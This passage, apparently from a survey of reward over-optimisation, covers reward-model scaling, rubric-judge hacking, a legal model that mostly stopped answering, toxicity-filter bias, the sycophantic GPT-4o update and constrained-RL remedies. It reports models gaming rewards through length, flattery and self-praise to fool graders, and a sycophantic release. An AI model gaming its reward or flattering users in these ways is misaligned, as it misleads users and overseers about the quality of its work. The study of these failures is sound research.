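Larger proxies and more labels both led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion one, but both peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger networks exploited faulty rewards more. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and both models had already learned from human demonstrations, whereas Pan and colleagues' simulated drivers learned from the faulty reward alone. So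 these results don't settle whether larger language models over-optimise more.

The shape of the curves is also evidence about the errors in a learned score. If the errors had been independent and normally distributed, the gold score would not have fallen. Gao and colleagues suspect that the fall is mainly what Manheim and Garrabrant call an extremal effect. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even after the extra length stops helping.

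Their formula also predicts what would happen if developers retrained the proxy on fresh labels along the way. Divide a total distance d into k equal legs, each with a new proxy. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each leg gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd·log k to the gold score. The researchers did not test this and expect it to fail once the legs become very short.

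The main weakness of the design is that the gold model isn't a person. Answers that mislead people count as good in the experiment if the gold model scores them highly. The gold model and the proxies also had the same architecture, so they may share errors that the comparison can't reveal. The language models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, so Gao and colleagues advise caution in extending the curves to more capable systems.

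*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the result to methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, and found that the reinforcement-learning curve fitted them with about half the error of a quadratic in KL. These judgements were independent in that GPT-4 didn't supply a reward for the training, but they weren't human judgements.

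### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more labels helped but couldn't find a clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They assume that the gold scores of possible answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. A policy that learns from M comparisons and stays within a KL budget of K can then improve the average gold score by at most

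σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The K in this formula limits how far the policy can shift towards the best answers. The other term limits how much can be learned from the comparisons about which answers are best. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The best of N normal draws is at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. The lower limit applies, so once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow in line with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

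The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. Ignoring the constants, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. A developer who started with 600 comparisons would need about 130 billion to double √(log M).

A test of the formula repeated the gold-model design with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The test used 128 prompts with 8,192 answers each, and measured the highest average gold score that best-of-n could reach with each proxy. For the smallest proxies, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The pattern held when noise changed a third of the labels. However, log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so this result doesn't clearly favour the theory's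 exact form, though the results for the larger proxies with noise-free labels do.

The theorem explains why gains level off, but not why they reverse. Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy, equal to the expected gold score given all the comparisons, to show that a policy can come close to the ceiling. Optimising harder against that proxy never lowers the expected gold score, so any fall must come from the errors of an actual trained proxy, which the formula doesn't describe. Their fits also concern the height of the peak, and a developer needs the gold score to locate it. The experiments used no human labels and didn't train the language model. They only selected or reweighted answers it had already written.

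### Rubrics and the models that grade them

With a rubric as the reward, training can exploit two sets of errors: those in the list of criteria and those of the language model that judges whether an answer meets them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as

J = r_true + B + ε

where B is the combined effect of the judge's biases and ε is noise. The biases include a preference for long answers, for flattery and for answers that vouch for their own quality. Noise that changes with every grading gives training nothing consistent to follow. A bias does, so training can raise B, and with it the score, without improving the answers.

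*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures over-optimisation during training. Every 20 steps, the judge that supplies the reward and a stronger "gold" judge from a different family of models both grade the system's answers to a separate set of prompts. The researchers track the gap between the two scores and the share of criteria that the training judge accepts but the gold judge rejects. They point out that the gold judge isn't ground truth, but argue that a fixed bias in either judge would only shift all its scores up or down, so it couldn't make the two judges' scores diverge over time.

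That argument is correct for a fixed bias, but a bias can matter more as training changes the answers. If both judges favour long answers and the answers keep getting longer, both scores will rise together and the gap will stay small. The judges also use the same criteria, so if a medical rubric omits drug interactions, both can give full marks to an answer that recommends a dangerous combination.

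There is evidence that omissions of this kind matter. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites experiments from the same year in which trained systems learned to meet a rubric's literal criteria while the overall quality of their answers declined. Other systems exploited the judge's biases. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier signs of the same problem, such as models that fooled the grader by adding long evaluations of their own work. It also notes concerns that when a model grades itself against a rubric, its improvements may not persist under a stronger evaluator.

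### A legal model that stopped answering

Questions with known answers remove the need for a second judge. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. Their reward was a weighted sum that ignored whether the answer was right:

reward = 1.0·(citations) + 0.7·(legal jargon) + 0.3·(length)

They standardised each component against the untrained model's responses and capped it at three standard deviations. During training the reward rose from about −0.5 to +1.7. The true reward gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, and it stayed near zero throughout. A test on 320 questions showed what had changed:

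| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with a yes-or-no answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Right answers, of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Right answers, of those answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

The model had mostly stopped giving answers. Sahoo and Shenk prove that never answering is an optimal policy for this reward, because the reward doesn't depend on whether a response contains an answer. But this only shows that including an answer doesn't increase the reward. If a response could include one without losing any citations, jargon or length, it would get the same reward.

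The limit on response length probably made the difference. The reward kept increasing with length up to about 308 words, but training and testing both cut responses off at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is fewer than 308 words. The model was instructed to put its answer at the end, so as responses grew from 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half, many would have been cut off before the answer. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or ran out of room, so their evidence doesn't establish the "strategic abstention" in their subtitle. A new test with a higher limit would help to settle this.

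The rise in accuracy among answered questions is also weak evidence that the model kept its legal ability. It is based on about 35 answers, and on a smaller test set this accuracy fell from 54.2% to 20.0% (one right answer out of five).

The experiment shows that a component's weight can be a poor guide to how much training will change it. Length had the smallest weight but changed more than either of the other components, relative to its usual variation, probably because writing more words is easy.

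Sahoo and Shenk had also built a score to flag responses that merely look lawyerly. It depended almost entirely on length, so it rose from 0.84 to 0.98 as the reward rose, and it stopped distinguishing good responses from bad ones. A held-out measure is of little use as a check if its main component is also part of the reward. A second check was meant to catch implausible citations. All 12 case names it found in one set of responses passed, but the only requirement for a bare case name was that each party's name have at least three letters.

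This was a single training run with a deliberately bad reward, so it provides little evidence of how often ordinary rewards fail. Wang and colleagues consider exploiting such surface features the most common form of reward hacking, and suggest that training favours these features because they are easier to produce than better reasoning.

### Lowering toxicity scores

Toxicity scores are closer to a damage score than any of these rewards, because they are meant to measure harm. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, to score text from a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. They removed documents with high scores from the training data, steered the model's output away from toxic text, and used a second classifier to choose among several candidate outputs, but they didn't use the score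 as a reward.

Together, these methods cut the chance that at least one of 25 continuations would be scored as toxic from 44% to 1% for non-toxic prompts, and from 87% to 8% for toxic ones. Human raters also judged the text less toxic. In general, the more a method lowered the automatic score, the less toxic raters found its text.

After the strongest interventions, raters judged most of the texts that still scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. This can happen without any change in the classifier. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are toxic, and the classifier flags 90% of the toxic texts and 2% of the harmless ones. It flags 90 toxic texts and 18 harmless ones, so 83% of its flags are correct. If training reduces the number of toxic texts to 5 in 1,000, the classifier flags about 4.5 toxic texts and 20 harmless ones, so only 18% of its flags are correct. Further reductions in the score then come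 mainly from removing harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags.

The harmless text that disappears isn't random. Among the texts that still scored above 0.5 after the strictest filtering of training data, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Filtering also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The decline was larger for text about women than about men, for text about marginalised ethnic groups than about European Americans, and for tweets in African-American English than in white-aligned English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) ran a similar test on tweets with different methods, and Welbl and colleagues report that their dialect findings agree with it.

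Some of this may be due to having less data. The strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents, which could hurt a rare dialect more even if the classifier had no bias against it. African-American English made up just 0.07% of the original documents. But the classifier was also more likely to label tweets in that dialect as toxic, so bias is plausibly part of the explanation.

By the automatic score, the filtered model still produced toxic text more often after prompts in African-American English (22% of the time) than after prompts in white-aligned English (14%). Human raters found no clear difference, though they judged only 100 samples in each condition.

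Measuring what the model can no longer say is harder than it looks. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter on the model's output accepts at least a fraction a of texts, it can't raise the average prediction loss per token by more than

−(log a)/n

for a document of n tokens. With a = 0.25 and n = 100, the limit is 0.014, which is too small to notice. The filter could be rejecting every text that mentions an actress. A low prediction loss is therefore poor evidence that a filter treats everyone equally.

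### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

The cause seems to have been a change in the balance among rewards. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI had trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which weakened the influence of its other reward models. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

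Adding a component can reverse which replies training favours, even if the existing weights stay the same. In an invented example, the existing reward models score a flattering reply 0.3 points lower than an honest one, so training favours honesty. The developer then adds a thumbs-up component with a weight of 0.5, and the flattering reply scores 0.8 points higher on it. The difference becomes −0.3 + 0.5(0.8) = +0.1, so training now favours flattery.

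OpenAI did run checks before the release. Some testers felt the model was slightly off, but they had not been explicitly told to look for sycophancy. The company also ran A/B tests, which gave the old and new versions to different users. People responded well to the new version, and OpenAI released it. Those tests were a poor check on this reward, because a user who likes being flattered will probably both press the thumbs-up button and prefer the flattering version. The testers' unease was more independent of the reward, but it was harder to express as a number.

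The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) adds that the company thought it had underestimated how users' preferences develop over time. All of this is OpenAI's own diagnosis of a single update, not an experiment that changed one reward at a time, so other changes in the update may have contributed.

### What each study counts as true welfare

The evidence for over-optimisation is only as good as the measure that stands in for true welfare, and these measures have different blind spots.

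| Study | Stand-in for true welfare | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | A formula the researchers wrote | Anything outside the formula |
| Gao and colleagues; Aouad and colleagues | A larger reward model | Errors it shares with the proxy |
| *Rubric Dropout* | A stronger judge with the same rubric | Harms that no criterion mentions |
| Sahoo and Shenk | An answer key | How harmful a wrong answer is |
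| Welbl and colleagues | Raters' judgements of toxicity | Harms other than toxicity |
| OpenAI | Complaints after release | Harms that users enjoy or don't notice |

Whether a result counts as a failure can depend on which measure stands in for welfare. In the diabetes task of Pan and colleagues, the faulty reward is based on the patient's health risk and the true reward on the cost of treatment, including emergency visits. Larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the total cost went up. The researchers priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units. A patient who can't afford insulin might agree that the cheaper treatment is better, but anyone who cares mainly about health would say that training on the "faulty" reward worked.

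The COVID result is open to a similar objection, since the larger networks kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, and the true reward fell because of political cost. So in two of the five cases where the true reward fell, people arguably fared better on the measures most of us would look at first. The objection doesn't apply to the traffic results, because no driver is better off stuck on a ramp indefinitely.

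The legal experiment depends even more on the choice. Before training, the model got 50% of the questions right and 40% wrong, for a true reward of 0.10. Afterwards it got 7.2% right and 3.7% wrong, for a true reward of 0.035. Accuracy fell by 43 points, but the true reward fell by only 0.065, because the model mostly stopped answering and a response without an answer scores zero. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, the model's value changes from 0.50 − 0.40c to 0.072 − 0.037c, which is an improvement when c is greater than about 1.2. In law, where people may act on bad advice, a wrong answer could easily be that harmful. The trained model would then be better than the original, although never answering would be better than both if c were above about 2.

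## Changing the score

The most direct response to a faulty damage score is to change what the system optimises. For example, a developer who can't justify any weight for distress relative to injuries can set a limit on distress instead.

### Limits in place of weights

With limits, the training problem becomes

maximise R(θ) subject to dᵢ(θ) ≤ bᵢ for every limited harm i

where R measures what the system is for, such as helpfulness, dᵢ is the average amount of harm i, and bᵢ is the most that the developer will accept. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets up the training of a language model in this way, with a separate threshold for each secondary objective.

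To train on this problem, developers usually convert it into a single formula, the Lagrangian:

L(θ, λ) = R(θ) − Σλᵢ(dᵢ(θ) − bᵢ)

Each λᵢ is a multiplier, which can't be negative. The algorithm alternates between changing the model to raise L and changing the multipliers. In its simplest form, the second step is

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + α(dᵢ − bᵢ))

where α is a step size. While the multipliers stay fixed, the system is training on a weighted damage score with λᵢ as the weights. The weight on a harm then rises if the harm is above its limit and falls if it is below.

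Suppose a chatbot with boldness x has helpfulness 10x − x² and causes harm x², and the limit on harm is 4. For a given λ, the best boldness is 5/(1 + λ). When λ = 0, x is 5 and the harm is 25. If α is 0.05, the first update raises λ to 1.05, which reduces the harm to about 5.9. Further updates move λ towards 1.5, where x is 2 and the harm is 4.

The final multiplier also shows the rate at which helpfulness trades off against harm. If the developer relaxed the limit slightly, helpfulness would rise by 1.5 for each extra unit of harm. So a limit implies a trade-off rate too, but the developer learns it at the end instead of choosing it at the start, and can tighten the limit if the rate looks indefensible.

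Limits also have a drawback, because a harm isn't penalized until it reaches its limit. If a care home allows 50 units of distress a week and currently has 20, a scheduling system could add 30 more to reduce injuries even slightly. The alternating updates may also fail to converge. Suppose three policies cause harms of (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6). Only the third meets a limit of 7 on each harm, but no set of weights gives it the lowest score. Training can then swing between the other two policies and meet the limits only on average.

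### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this method to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train a chatbot on people's judgements. Crowdworkers ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each answer as safe or harmful. Separating the questions seems to have made them easier to answer. Raters agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

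Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a "cost model" on the safety data. A limit on cost needs a meaningful zero, which rankings alone can't provide. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every cost would leave its predictions unchanged. They therefore added terms to the cost model's loss that push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

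The original constraint required every possible answer to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so the revised constraint limits the average cost instead.

Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%. This drop reflects the whole programme, including new human labels in each round, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the multiplier.

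A better test compared Safe RLHF's adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved results on one aim but worsened them on the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still rated the results below Safe RLHF's. In a well-behaved problem, training from the start with the weight fixed at the multiplier's final value gives the same optimum. The test included no weights between 2 and 5, so it may have missed a good one. The adjustable multiplier is still useful if it finds that weight without a search.

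### What the successors changed

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) criticises both the cost model and the multiplier. It argues that rankings outweigh the safety labels in training, because six answers to a prompt produce 15 comparisons but only six labels. The cost model could therefore give a safe answer a positive cost, which marks it as unsafe, merely because other answers were safer.

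This doesn't seem to follow from Dai and colleagues' loss, which includes two label terms for every comparison. Suppose the cost of the most harmful of several safe answers has risen to zero while the others' costs are negative. Each label term pulls that cost down with a force of 1/2, and each comparison pulls it up with a force of less than 1/2, so it should go back below zero.

Pandit and colleagues have better evidence that the cost model reacts to keywords. When a novelist asked how a character could realistically pick a lock, the model assigned a cost of 0.80, on the unsafe side, to a reply that recommended calling a locksmith. A limit on this cost would discourage the reply even though it is harmless.

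In place of the multiplier they use a fixed penalty:

R(θ) − λ·max(0, C(θ) − b)

where C is the average cost and b its limit. In the boldness example, any λ of at least 1.5 holds the harm at exactly 4, but λ = 1 allows 6.25. The same thing can happen with an adjustable multiplier that has a ceiling, as in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If the ceiling were 1, harm in the example would also stay at 6.25.

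Exceeding the limit by ε lowers the objective by λε, so it raises the objective overall only if the reward rises by more than λε. The excess is therefore at most the gap between the highest and lowest possible rewards, divided by λ. Pandit and colleagues prove a bound half this size, which is correct if rewards can't be negative, but their stated assumption allows negative rewards. In practice they use a moderate λ without calculating the bound. They also apply the limit only to the average across answers, because limiting every answer would make training brittle. Yet in their introduction they call per-answer guarantees essential against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

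Human raters preferred the new system in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The system had a new cost model as well as the new penalty, so we can't tell from that figure which of them helped.

A model that stays within a limit on harm during training may exceed it on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) address this in two steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. During training, they require the model's average harm score plus a multiple of the score's standard deviation to stay within the limit. They then test the finished model on held-back prompts, and accept it only if an upper confidence bound on its average harm score is also within the limit.

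Suppose 4,000 held-back answers have an average cost of −0.10 with a standard deviation of 3, and the limit is zero. The 90% upper bound is −0.10 + 1.28 × 3/√4000 ≈ −0.04, so the model passes. With only 1,000 answers, the bound would be about +0.02, and the procedure would return "no solution found".

In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, no unsafe model got through. That is encouraging, but at 95% confidence the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9.5%. Chittepu and colleagues also compared their method with Safe RLHF by training one model with each method at five different limits. Their method met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 judged the new method's answers more helpful in 55 and less helpful in 30, and more harmless in 46 and less harmless in 29.

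The guarantee covers the cost model's score and assumes that users' prompts resemble those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues dropped the label terms that fixed the meaning of zero in Safe RLHF and trained the cost model on rankings alone, so its zero has no fixed meaning. Adding 5 to every cost would fit the rankings equally well but could turn a pass into a fail.

Even if the developer carefully verifies that the average cost is within a limit, a single answer can also have a very high cost. If 99 answers each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a successor called RAD that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. The paper's own method does not change the trained model. It sets the trade-off between reward and cost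 while the model is writing, much like applying weights after training.

### Caps and diminishing returns

Developers can also keep a single score but change how much each extra unit of a component counts. For a harm, the simplest version is a floor, which replaces dᵢ with max(dᵢ, fᵢ) so that the system gains nothing by reducing harm i below fᵢ.

A floor on the score is useful when low readings are mostly measurement error, as with a toxicity classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless texts. A floor at 2% removes the chatbot's incentive to avoid those texts once its score reaches 2%. But the chatbot could also reach 2% by dropping harmless texts and keeping some toxic ones, so the floor reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

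A cap on a reward works in the same way. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes constrained PPO, which sets the cap from evidence. The developer first trains a system to maximise the reward model's score and plots the result against a gold model, like the one Gao and colleagues used, to find the reward beyond which a higher score brings no real improvement. A second run then trains the system to reach that target while staying close to its starting policy. The weight on the reward model is a multiplier between −1 and 1, and a negative weight pulls an excessive reward back down. The first run is difficult because it needs a measure good enough to show where real improvement stops.

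A smoother transformation follows from the Bradley–Terry model. If a reference answer has a score of r₀, then σ(r − r₀) is the probability that a person prefers the new answer to it. With several reward models, a developer can add the logarithms of these probabilities:

Σ log σ(rᵢ − r₀ᵢ)

Suppose the reference scores are zero, one answer scores 6 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and another scores 1.5 on both. The first answer has the higher plain sum (4 against 3), but the second has the higher sum when each score is replaced by the logarithm of its sigmoid (−0.40 against −2.13). If the two judgements are independent, the second answer has a 67% chance of beating the reference on both counts, compared with 12% for the first.

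This addresses both bad trades and extreme errors. Raising the first answer's helpfulness from 6 to 60, perhaps through an error in the reward model, would increase its total by only about 0.002. But an ordinary error can still change the ranking. If the first answer's harmlessness were mistakenly scored at 1.5, that answer would overtake the second.

The extreme version counts only the worst component. Dai and colleagues' safety labels follow this rule, since an answer is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories.

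None of these transformations adds a harm that the score leaves out. The legal model that mostly stopped answering had a cap on every component of its reward, but no component measured whether its answers were right.

### Several scorers

If one reward model misjudges an answer, another may judge it correctly. A developer with several scorers for the same harm can average them, use the worst score, or add a penalty for disagreement. Suppose that three scorers estimate the damage done by each of three answers:

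| Answer | Damage estimates | Average | Worst case | Average + 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 1, 7 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| Q | 3.2, 3.4, 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| X | 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Averaging selects P over Q even though the third scorer rates P as very harmful, while the other two rules select Q. Their caution is useful if that scorer has detected a real problem. If it has only reacted to an unfamiliar word, the system will learn to avoid harmless answers that any one scorer rates badly, which may increase needless refusals.

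Like plain averaging, the other two rules can't correct an error that all the scorers share, so they select X even if it causes 10 units of harm that every scorer overlooks. Training may even concentrate on such answers, because the worst-case rule removes the reward for exploiting one scorer's errors but not for exploiting shared ones.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studied groups of reward models in the same kind of set-up as Gao and colleagues, and found that the groups reduced over-optimisation. The paper presents them partly as an alternative to larger reward models, which are expensive because developers build them from extensively pretrained language models. But reward models that start from the same language model and learn from the same human comparisons are likely to share errors. Neth makes a related objection, that a set of proxies can still miss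 features that nobody can measure.

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) takes the worst case over every reward model the method allows, not just a few trained ones. Leaving out the KL penalty, it rates a policy π by

min over r of { η·(average r under π − average r under a baseline policy) + loss of r on the human comparisons }

where η controls how pessimistic the rating is. An imagined opponent picks the reward model r that makes the policy look worst relative to the baseline, but pays for any failure to fit the human data. If people have compared many answers like the policy's, the opponent can't call those answers bad without a large loss. If such comparisons are scarce, it can, so the policy gets little credit for a high score in unfamiliar territory.

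This method is aimed at errors caused by too little data, and it doesn't help if the data are biased. When raters consistently prefer flattery, a reward model that rewards flattery fits the comparisons well, and the opponent gains nothing by picking one that favors honesty.

### Treating the score as evidence

A system could also be uncertain about the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mention that an AI system could learn people's preferences from proxy metrics, among other sources. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell had earlier proposed with other colleagues, uses the designer's choice of score as evidence of what the designer wanted.

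The method assumes that the designer had certain situations in mind and chose a score that works well in them. If T is the true harm function, then

P(written score | T) ∝ exp(−β × true harm, under T, of the behaviour that the score produces in the design setting)

where β measures how reliably the designer picks good scores. Bayes' rule converts this into a probability for each possible T, given the score that the designer wrote. The system then plans with those probabilities in mind, and may give extra weight to bad outcomes.

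Suppose a robot delivers medicines in a hospital. Its designer tested it in empty corridors and wrote a score that counts only minutes of delay. In the hospital, the robot can take a five-minute route through a ward, where it will wake a patient, or an eight-minute route that disturbs nobody. If it minimises the score, it goes through the ward.

Now suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that waking a patient is harmless and 0.5 that it is as bad as ten minutes of delay. No route in the design setting could wake anyone, so the designer would have been equally likely to write this score in either case. The score therefore provides no evidence about waking patients, and both probabilities stay at 0.5. The expected harm is 5 + 0.5(10) = 10 on the ward route and 8 on the other, so the robot takes the longer route.

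If the design setting had included the ward, the omission of wakings from the score would be informative. Suppose the designer could have written either this minutes-only score or one that counts a waking as ten minutes, and let β be 1. A designer who cared about waking patients would have written the minutes-only score with probability 1/(1 + e⁷), or about 0.1%, compared with about 95% for a designer who didn't care. The robot could then conclude that waking patients is almost certainly harmless and take the short route.

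This addresses the uncounted harms that are hardest for the other remedies, but only if the robot can represent them. It has to detect that the ward contains sleeping patients and represent the possibility that waking them is bad. The result also depends on the prior probability the robot assigns to that possibility. At only 20%, the ward route would have an expected harm of 7, and the robot would take it. A robot that always planned for the worst case would avoid the ward at any probability above zero, but it would also avoid new floor tiles if it could represent a reason they might matter.

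### Revising the score during training

A score that works at the start of training may stop working later, so a developer can replace it along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how to do this in their model of limited resources. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

which is how fast true utility, U, rises for each unit of the limited resource spent on attribute i. In the ward with nine units of effort, the sensitivity of each kind of care is 12/(1 + effort)². If the split among falls, pressure sores and mobility is (2, 2, 5), the sensitivities are 1.33, 1.33 and 0.33, so extra effort is worth most on falls and sores.

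They prove that if the score counts the attributes with the highest sensitivities, any sufficiently small improvement in the score also improves true utility. The proof assumes that the system is efficient, meaning it reduces an uncounted attribute only to free resources for a counted one. Without this assumption, a system could greatly reduce mobility to prevent a tiny number of falls, and the only safe choice in the worst case would be to switch it off immediately.

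In the ward, the sensitivities become equal when the effort is split (3, 3, 3). If the system moves half a unit of effort a week away from mobility, it reaches that split in four weeks, and the developer has to revise the score or stop the system by then.

Another version can correct a system that has already gone too far. The score counts only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds everything else constant. At (3.5, 3.5, 2), mobility is the most sensitive, and falls and sores tie for least sensitive. With effort on sores fixed, the best split of the rest is 2.75 each for falls and mobility, which lowers true harm from 9.33 to 9.07. Repeating this with sores and falls gives about (3.1, 3.1, 2.75) and a true harm of 9.02. Further rounds approach the lowest possible value, 9.

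Neth objects that this requires measurements people didn't have, which is why they used a proxy. To know the sensitivities, the developer has to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility. The system also has to hold the other attributes constant, which is hard if nobody can measure them.

The objection is decisive for harms that nobody can detect, but less so for those that are merely difficult to measure. A ward can't test every patient's mobility after every scheduling decision, so mobility can't easily be part of the reward. But the ward could test 20 patients a month, which might be enough to show that mobility is getting worse and that the next version of the score should count it. The developer would know the sensitivities only roughly and would lose the guarantee of reaching the optimum.

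Revising a learned score means collecting new human judgements of what the system now produces. Dai and colleagues did this in each of their three rounds. The system had learned to handle most of the original safety prompts safely, so from the second round researchers also attacked it to find new prompts that still led to unsafe responses. Human comparisons imply that the final model would beat the starting one about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. But the study did not include a comparison run that trained for as long on the first round's reward and cost models, so it doesn't show how much of this large improvement came from the new judgements.

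The cost model correctly classified 95.6% of test answers as safe or harmful in the first round, but only about 85% in the next two. This may be because harmful answers became less obvious as the system improved. If so, the developer needs better judgements each round, not just more. Wang and colleagues argue that evaluators and policies that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots. People who miss a subtle medical error in the first round may miss it again in the third, when the system may be making it more often.

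## Limiting how far the score is optimised

A developer who has no better score to offer can still limit how far the system goes to lower the existing one.

### KL penalties

The usual limit in training language models is the KL penalty, which makes the objective

average reward − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

With −D as the reward, the best policy under this objective gives each output x its reference-policy probability multiplied by a factor proportional to e^(−D(x)/β). If one output scores a unit lower than another, its probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from the reference to lower the score. Instead of fixing β, some developers choose a target for the KL divergence and adjust β during training to stay near it.

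As before, D = T + ε, where T is true harm and ε is the score's error, so the factor is e^(−T/β) times e^(−ε/β). If harm and error are independent, only e^(−T/β) changes the distribution of harm, shifting it towards lower values. If both are also normally distributed with variance 1, setting β to 1 lowers the average score by 2 and average harm by 1. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if true utility and error are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, average utility grows without limit as β approaches zero.

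A KL penalty doesn't limit how far the score can fall if the score's understatement of harm has a heavy tail, meaning one that shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that, under the reference policy, the chance that the score understates an output's harm by more than t is 1/t³. Outputs beyond that threshold then have an average understatement of 1.5t. A policy that produces outputs whose harm is understated by more than 1,000 one time in 100, and otherwise copies the reference, lowers its average score by about 15 at a KL of 0.15. If it instead produces outputs whose harm is understated by more than a million one time in 100,000, its average score still falls by about 15, but at a KL of only 0.0003. So for any penalty weight β above zero, some policy can reach an arbitrarily low average score with almost no penalty.

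If utility is light-tailed, a policy with a KL near zero must have nearly the same average utility as the reference. The score then improves without limit while people fare no better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although people fare no worse than they would without training. Their proof for language models assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, but doesn't require harm and error to be independent. It shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training would find them. They think training with a fixed β would more likely raise both the reward and the KL. They are more worried about a cap on the KL, because a system already at the cap could still raise its reward by making its good answers worse and its faulty ones more extreme.

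A damage score that can't go below zero rules out this construction, since it can fall by no more than its current average. But a KL penalty can also fail without a heavy tail. Take the earlier example in which true harm has a standard deviation of 1 and the score is exact, except for one output in 100,000 with a harm 10 above average and a score 10 below. The best policies for three values of β are:

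| β | KL | Average score | Share of exceptional outputs | Average true harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | −0.5 | 0.1% | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1.4 | −2.1 | 12% | +0.3 |
| 0.5 | 11.5 | −10.0 | 99.8% | +10.0 |

Halving β from 2 to 1 turns an improvement into a loss, and nothing in the score gives this away.

To find out which kind of tail real reward models have, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 random token strings, and used the larger one to score 16,000 chatbot-written texts as well. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random strings. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, and its KL divergence from the chatbot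 would be more than 13 because the chatbot would almost never write that string itself.

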